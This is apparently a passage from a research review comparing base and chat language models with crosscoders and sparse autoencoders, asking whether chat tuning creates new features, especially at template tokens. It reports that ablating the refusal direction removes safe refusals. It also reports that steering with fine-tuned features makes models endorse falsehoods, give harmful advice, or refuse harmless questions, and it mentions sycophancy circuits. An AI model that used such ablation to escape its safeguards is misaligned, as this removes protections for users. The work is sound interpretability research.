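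The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of AdvBench requests when Du and colleagues used plain labels. Yu and colleagues, who used the models' own chat templates to find their circuits, measured 55% for Llama-3-8B on HarmBench. The two studies used different models, requests and ways of counting refusals, so the gap doesn't show that the template raises the refusal rate.

Even the label "assistant" contributes to the refusals. A base model predicts what a character with that label would write next, and a polite assistant is likely to decline to help with a crime. A character labelled "henchman" would probably refuse less often. Testing several labels on the same requests would show how much of the 48% comes from the role in the prompt.

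### What chat training adds

A model can learn to represent harm and write refusals without chat training. The Olmo results with matched prompts show the representation of harm developing during pretraining, and the finished chat model still responds to it. All three base models in the 2024 experiments wrote refusals when steered. Qi and colleagues likewise found that Llama 2's base model almost always stayed harmless once its reply began with an apology.

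Chat training mainly adds a reliable link between representing a request as harmful and refusing it. Base models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, but the rate depends heavily on the prompt, and in the 2024 test they didn't refuse about half of the harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues looked for this link by translating middle-layer states directly into words. In the chat version of Llama 2, the states translated into negative words for harmful requests and positive words for ordinary ones. In the base version, they translated into neutral words such as "answer" for both. But the method shows which words a model is about to write, so a model that isn't about to refuse would give this result whether or not it represented the harmful requests as harmful.

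The link seems to form differently in different model families. In Qwen, and less clearly in Gemma, chat training strengthened a direction that the base model already used. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal directions of the base and chat models. That is about twice the level expected by chance but far below the 0.76 for the moral directions, so a general rotation during fine-tuning can't explain the low similarity. The similarity also stayed flat across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the base model wasn't gradually moving toward the chat model's direction. These results are comparisons of angles, and the study didn't test whether the chat model's direction would make the base model refuse.

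Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for a direction that controls refusal at successive stages of OLMo 2 1B. The base model hardly refused any of 60 harmful prompts, and ablating its direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablating the direction reduced refusals, with a larger effect at later stages. The base result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ablation can't reduce a refusal rate already close to zero. Adding the direction from a later stage to the base model, as the 2024 researchers did, would be a fairer test.

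Labunets also suggests why chat training might produce a single direction. Developers' example refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so each training step pushes the model's states in a similar way. Labunets tested this by fine-tuning the finished model to refuse chemistry questions. Refusals with more varied openings spread the change over more directions and made ablation less effective. On this account, the direction reflects the wording of the training examples as well as anything the base model had learned about harm.

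## Does chat tuning create new features, and at which tokens do they appear?

If the refusal direction partly reflects the wording of the training examples, chat training may have added directions that pretraining never produced. Some researchers think fine-tuning creates new features, while others think it mostly causes feature drift, meaning that it changes when features already in the base model activate.

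A chat model may have a feature that activates when a user asks for dangerous instructions. If chat training created the feature, the base model never used that direction. If the feature drifted, the base model used the same direction for something related, such as forum posts in which people decline to help, and chat training made it activate at the end of a user's request. The two models' internal states would differ on such a request in either case, so measuring a difference isn't enough to tell which happened.

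### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one set of features from both models at once. Both models process the same text. At each token, a single encoder takes the two residual stream vectors and computes one activation $f_j$ for each feature $j$. Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from the same activations:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

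Each feature therefore has two directions, one per model. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's states, its base direction should shrink to zero length. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A feature whose chat and base directions have equal length scores 0.5. A feature with a chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 0.1 scores 0.975. Features that score 0.9 or more are labeled "chat-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared.

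### False chat-only features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The usual training method gave them 3,176 chat-only features, but many of these were hard to interpret. The cause lay in the term that keeps most features inactive, known as an L1 penalty:

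$$\mu \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty grows with the length of each direction, there are two ways it can produce a chat-only feature for a concept that both models have.

Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's state and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. Dropping the base direction slightly reduces both the penalty and the accuracy. If the reduction in penalty outweighs the loss of accuracy, training sets the direction to zero, even though the base model still represents the concept.

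Latent decoupling splits a shared concept into one feature for each model. If the activation is 1 and each direction has length 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate together each have a penalty of 1, for the same total of 2, so training can end with either arrangement.

To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a chat-only feature is present in the base model. For a target vector $y_i$ at each token $i$, they found the scale at which the feature fits best:

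$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2$$

They did this for both models and divided the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Suppose that when the feature is active, the concept is always present in the chat model at strength 1, but in the base model only half the time and at strength 0.4. The ratio is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

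The two ratios detect different faults because they have different targets. The error ratio's target is whatever the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained, so a high value indicates complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio's target is the crosscoder's reconstruction, so a high value means that other features already supply the concept to the base model, as in latent decoupling. With the L1 penalty, chat-only features had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features.

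BatchTopK training drops the penalty. It instead keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept then becomes wasteful, because it takes up two of those places when a shared feature would take up only one.

Minder and colleagues compared the two methods on five pairs of models. In the table, a feature counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

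| Fine-tuned model | Features found only after fine-tuning, L1 | False | Features found only after fine-tuning, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

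BatchTopK labels far fewer features chat-only, but it finds more that really are specific to chat. In Gemma, 301 of its features had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Raising the limit to 0.4 increases the BatchTopK count to 979. Features therefore don't divide cleanly into old and new, and 134 is not a firm estimate of how many features chat training created.

BatchTopK also favours shared features. It selects a feature that lowers each model's error by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, over one that lowers only the chat model's error by 1.0. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested crosscoders on artificial data in which they knew which concepts each model had. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more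 exclusive concepts but usually produced more false ones.

The zeros for medicine and reasoning may therefore mean only that the changes were small. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) examined ten models fine-tuned for narrow behaviours, such as repeating a false fact about baking. BatchTopK crosscoders found features that controlled the behaviour in at most half of them. A version with an extra loss term for the difference between the two models' states found such features in all ten. Given two identical copies of one model, this version scored every non-shared feature between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term doesn't seem to produce false differences.

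### What the chat-specific features represent

The chat-only features found with BatchTopK in Gemma mostly concern what matters in a conversation with an assistant. One fires when the model lacks access to information it needs. It activates strongly on "What is the current Gold price?" and not at all on "What determines the current Gold price?" Another tracks how much detail the user wants. Its activation was 82 for a detailed apple cake recipe and 0 for a one-sentence recipe.

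Several features concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. A feature for harmful instructions had an activation of 76 on a request to build a bomb and 0 on a message expressing dislike of French people. A feature for stereotypes had an activation of 0 on the bomb request and 48 on the message about French people. Other refusal features respond to sensitive content in general, or to the model having already refused.

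Minder and colleagues then steered the model with two of these directions on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the model first declined, saying that cheesemaking requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature at five times its maximum activation, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. Both replies then answered the question. This result comes from only one prompt, but it is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that directions from different kinds of refusal change how a model refuses.

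In a larger test, the researchers measured how much these features contribute to the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's states at the crosscoder's layer, added the chat directions of selected features, and ran the rest of the chat model from there. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's on 512 conversations.

For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked features by relative decoder norm and took the top 3,176, to match the number from the L1 crosscoder. Adding the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50% on the second to tenth tokens of the reply, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. The norm therefore identifies features that matter in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half reduced the divergence more than the higher-ranked half on these tokens.

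Using all the features reduced the divergence by 78% on those early tokens and by 59% over full replies. Over full replies, however, using the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than using the features did. A list of chat-specific features therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed later in the reply.

### How many of these features activate at template tokens

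Of the chat-only features, 40% activate mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Template tokens are a small part of most conversations, so this is a strong concentration. The shares vary widely between features:

| What activates the feature | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The model has refused | 96.6% |
| The user wants a detailed answer | 93.3% |
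| A joke has just ended | 68.3% |
| The user wants text rewritten | 58.7% |
| The user has said something false (one feature) | 47.5% |
| The model lacks access to information | 38.7% |
| The user wants harmful instructions | 27.0% |
| The user has said something false (another feature) | 16.0% |

One of the two features for false statements may detect the falsehood in the user's words, while the other may store the result where the reply can use it. Tracing information from the first to the second would test this.

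"Template tokens" here includes the markers that open the user's turn as well as the template region just before a reply. The refusal feature at the top of the table activates after the model has refused, so it records that refusal and can't have helped cause it.

Whether the training text includes the template may affect how many chat-only features a crosscoder finds. In an earlier L1 crosscoder for the same two models and layer, trained without Gemma's template, 265 of the 16,384 features (1.6%) were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. They suggest the missing template and the earlier crosscoder's smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the difference.

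### Changing only the template positions

Minder and colleagues also built a hybrid without using any features. They took the chat model's state at template tokens and the base model's state at all other tokens, then ran the remaining layers of the chat model on this mixture.

Restoring the template states left a KL divergence of 0.507 on the second to tenth tokens of the reply and 0.239 over full replies. These values were equal to or slightly better than those from adding the more chat-specific half of the top features at every position. Because that half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, the original gap there must have been about 1.0. The original gap over full replies was less than a third as large. Restoring the template states therefore closed about half of the early gap, but probably no more than about a third of the gap over full replies.

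The measurement leaves out the first token of the reply because the divergence there would be almost zero by construction. The model predicts that token at the last template position, where the hybrid has the chat model's exact state. But most refusals begin at the first token, so the test doesn't directly measure the decision whether to refuse.

The experiment shows that chat-specific information is present at the template tokens by the middle of the network, but not that the network computed it there. The chat model had already run its earlier layers on the whole prompt, so attention could have brought in results computed at the tokens of the user's message.

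Part of the improvement may also occur because base models have had little or no training on template markers. In the Llama models, the base and chat versions had such different embeddings for some markers that the researchers replaced these markers with ordinary tokens such as line breaks. This wasn't necessary for Gemma, but its base model may still process the markers poorly, in which case any better state at those positions would help. Swapping in the chat model's states at an equal number of positions in the user's message would show how much of the effect is specific to the template.

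### The evidence for drift

Galichin and colleagues started by training SAEs on the base versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. For each model they used three layers, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network.

The variance that the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5% when the base models processed conversations instead of web text, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat models replaced the base models. So most of the loss came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models and conversations. This may understate the gap, since the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training text. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

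These SAEs might transfer simply because fine-tuning barely changed the models' states. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran each pair of models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two models' states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens across the six models was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers. They computed two measures on these diverged tokens.

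The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat model's state with the distance between the two models' states:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}})}$$

The intersection ratio compares the sets of features that are active for each state:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

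Suppose the base state is $(4, 0)$, the chat state is $(3, 3)$, and the SAE reconstructs the chat state as $(2, 1)$. The squared distance from the chat state is 1 + 4 = 5 for the reconstruction and 1 + 9 = 10 for the base state, so the explained ratio is 0.5. Suppose also that features 1, 2 and 3 are active for the base state and features 2, 3 and 4 for the chat state. The two states share two of the four features active in either, so the intersection ratio is also 0.5.

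In the real models, the explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each state activates 100 features, so an intersection ratio in that range means the two models shared 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the base model's features can describe the chat model's states, but that different features are active in the two models.

Neither measure rules out new features. The explained ratio is low partly because of how the researchers selected the tokens. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2, and the distance grows as the similarity falls. An SAE with a squared error below 0.2 would therefore score below 1 on every token at or below that similarity, so the ratio mostly shows that the SAE reconstructs well.

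The intersection ratio would drop under either account. If fine-tuning had added a new direction, the base model's SAE would have to approximate it with a mixture of old features, and these would differ from the ones active in the base model. Comparing these tokens with ones that hadn't diverged would at least show how much the active features normally differ.

Similar activations also remain a good explanation for most of the text, since between 83% and 87% of tokens had not diverged by this definition. However, the test used web text without a chat template, where chat training should change the least, so the share of diverged tokens could be much higher in conversations.

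### Building refusal from old features

The refusal case study of Galichin and colleagues does use the template. They computed the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the last template token in layer 15. They then ranked the base SAE's features by how much more each activated on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's states and once using the base model's. For each ranking, they approximated the refusal direction as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the top features, using only positive weights.

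| Features used | Cosine similarity, ranked in the chat model | Cosine similarity, ranked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five features appeared in both sets of 64. In the chat model, ablating the approximation built from the 64 chat-ranked features lowered the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as ablating the true refusal direction did. Ablating the base-ranked approximation lowered it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-ranked approximation made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts, while adding the base-ranked one made it refuse less than 5% of them.

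A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the reconstruction captures 0.51², or 26%, of the direction's squared length, compared with about 3% for 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The missing part may not be new, as it could be spread thinly across many old features. Yeo and colleagues reached a similarity of 0.86 with base-model SAEs for the same chat model when they didn't limit the reconstruction to a short list of features.

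Ablating a direction with a similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction stopped nearly all refusals, even though it removes only 26% of a vector that points along the refusal direction. The effects of removing it at every layer may have accumulated, or refusal may depend mainly on the part of the refusal direction that the 64 features captured. Ablating other directions with the same similarity, built from features unrelated to harm, would show whether these 64 features matter.

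The two rankings also differ in prompt format as well as in fine-tuning, because the base model received a line break in place of the template. Some of the difference between the two sets of features could therefore come from the format rather than from fine-tuning. The researchers treat refusal as absent from base models, but base models do refuse some harmful requests.

### What each method counts as new

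The two studies differ more in their definition of a new feature than in their findings about the networks. A crosscoder computes one activation per feature, shared by both models, on the same text. If an old direction becomes active in the chat model on text where it is inactive in the base model, the crosscoder needs a chat-only feature to represent it. Chat-only features can therefore be old directions that activate on different text or entirely new directions, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two.

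An SAE trained only on the base model has the opposite limitation, because it can represent a new direction only as a mixture of old ones. The same change could therefore appear as a new feature in a crosscoder but as drift in a base SAE.

Minder and colleagues used the L1 crosscoder, a method designed to find new features, and found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose directions had a similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs activated mostly in different contexts, as one would expect if the models used the same direction at different times. This is direct, though partial, evidence of drift.

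In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only features had a similarity above 0.9 to any shared or base-leaning feature, so they don't look like exact copies of old features with new triggers. They could still be combinations of old features, or match directions that the base model uses but the crosscoder failed to learn.

Jiralerspong and Bricken distinguish between a representation and a concept. If only one model has a direction for a concept, the other may still represent that concept differently. In early tests on base and fine-tuned versions of one model, they also found "mirror features", which are exclusive to one model but resemble features exclusive to the other. A chat-only feature for harmful requests would therefore not show that the base model lacks a concept of harm.

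### Steering the original model

Adding a seemingly new feature to the model from before fine-tuning can test whether its direction already existed there. Kassem and colleagues did this with features from their narrowly fine-tuned models, most of which started from chat models. The original model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but endorsed it when the researchers added the feature from the model trained on that falsehood. Features from models trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice also made the original models give harmful answers.

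The researchers interpret the harmful-advice result as an ability that was present but inactive. Steering supports only the narrower conclusion that the original model's later layers can turn this direction into the behaviour. The original model might never produce the direction by itself. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes those later layers only slightly, so they would probably respond much the same way even if the direction were new. Finding text that activates the direction in the original model would be better evidence that the feature existed before fine-tuning.

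One feature also suggests that fine-tuning can change how existing refusal mechanisms work. Kassem and colleagues found it in the models trained on bad advice, and it made both the original and fine-tuned models refuse harmless questions. Subtracting it made the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Changes in strength and computation

Two studies from 2026 find that instruction tuning strengthens existing components. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attention heads involved when the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B agree with a user's opinion. The two models shared seven of their ten most important early heads and nine of their ten most important late heads. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

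*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines how the remaining neurons compensate when an experimenter removes one. The base models already showed this compensation, and instruction tuning amplified it in Qwen and Mistral. Two neurons opposed the model's answer only weakly before tuning but clearly afterwards.

Both results fit the drift account, as does Venhoff and colleagues' argument that training on reasoning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. However, fine-tuning can't add heads or neurons, so finding the same ones at work doesn't rule out that they write new directions to the residual stream.

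*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies changes in computation. It adds an adapter beside each MLP of the frozen base model, and the adapter learns a sparse approximation of how fine-tuning changed that MLP's output. These adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. An adapter feature could detect one direction that already existed in the base model and write to another. The network would then have learned a step it couldn't perform before, although a base SAE would show only a new pattern of activation.

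### What the template tokens mean for both accounts

The concentration at template tokens seems at first to suggest that chat tuning creates new features. A request for a detailed answer, or a question that the model can't answer without current information, matters most just before an assistant replies. A summary of such requests is less useful to a base model trained on web pages, and there is no reason for it to store one at a marker that rarely appeared in its training data.

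For the same reason, though, template tokens are where a crosscoder is most likely to label an old direction chat-only. Suppose the base model has a danger direction that is active at the word "bomb", and chat training makes the same direction active at "assistant" in position 25. The base model's state at position 25 contains no sign of danger, so the crosscoder would need a chat-only feature there. The 40% figure is therefore good evidence that chat training puts information in new places, but much weaker evidence that it creates new directions.

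The drift account also needs evidence from template tokens. The explained and intersection ratios come from web text, so they don't show what happens at those tokens. The refusal case study does examine a template token in the chat model, but compares it with a line break in the base model. Sofroniew and colleagues provide some support, since they found similar emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model at the end of the header, which is an ordinary colon.

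Neither account can be limited to the template tokens. When Minder and colleagues restored the chat model's states at those tokens, about half of the early gap in predictions and most of the gap over full replies remained. For example, 73% of the activations of the feature for harmful instructions occur outside the template.
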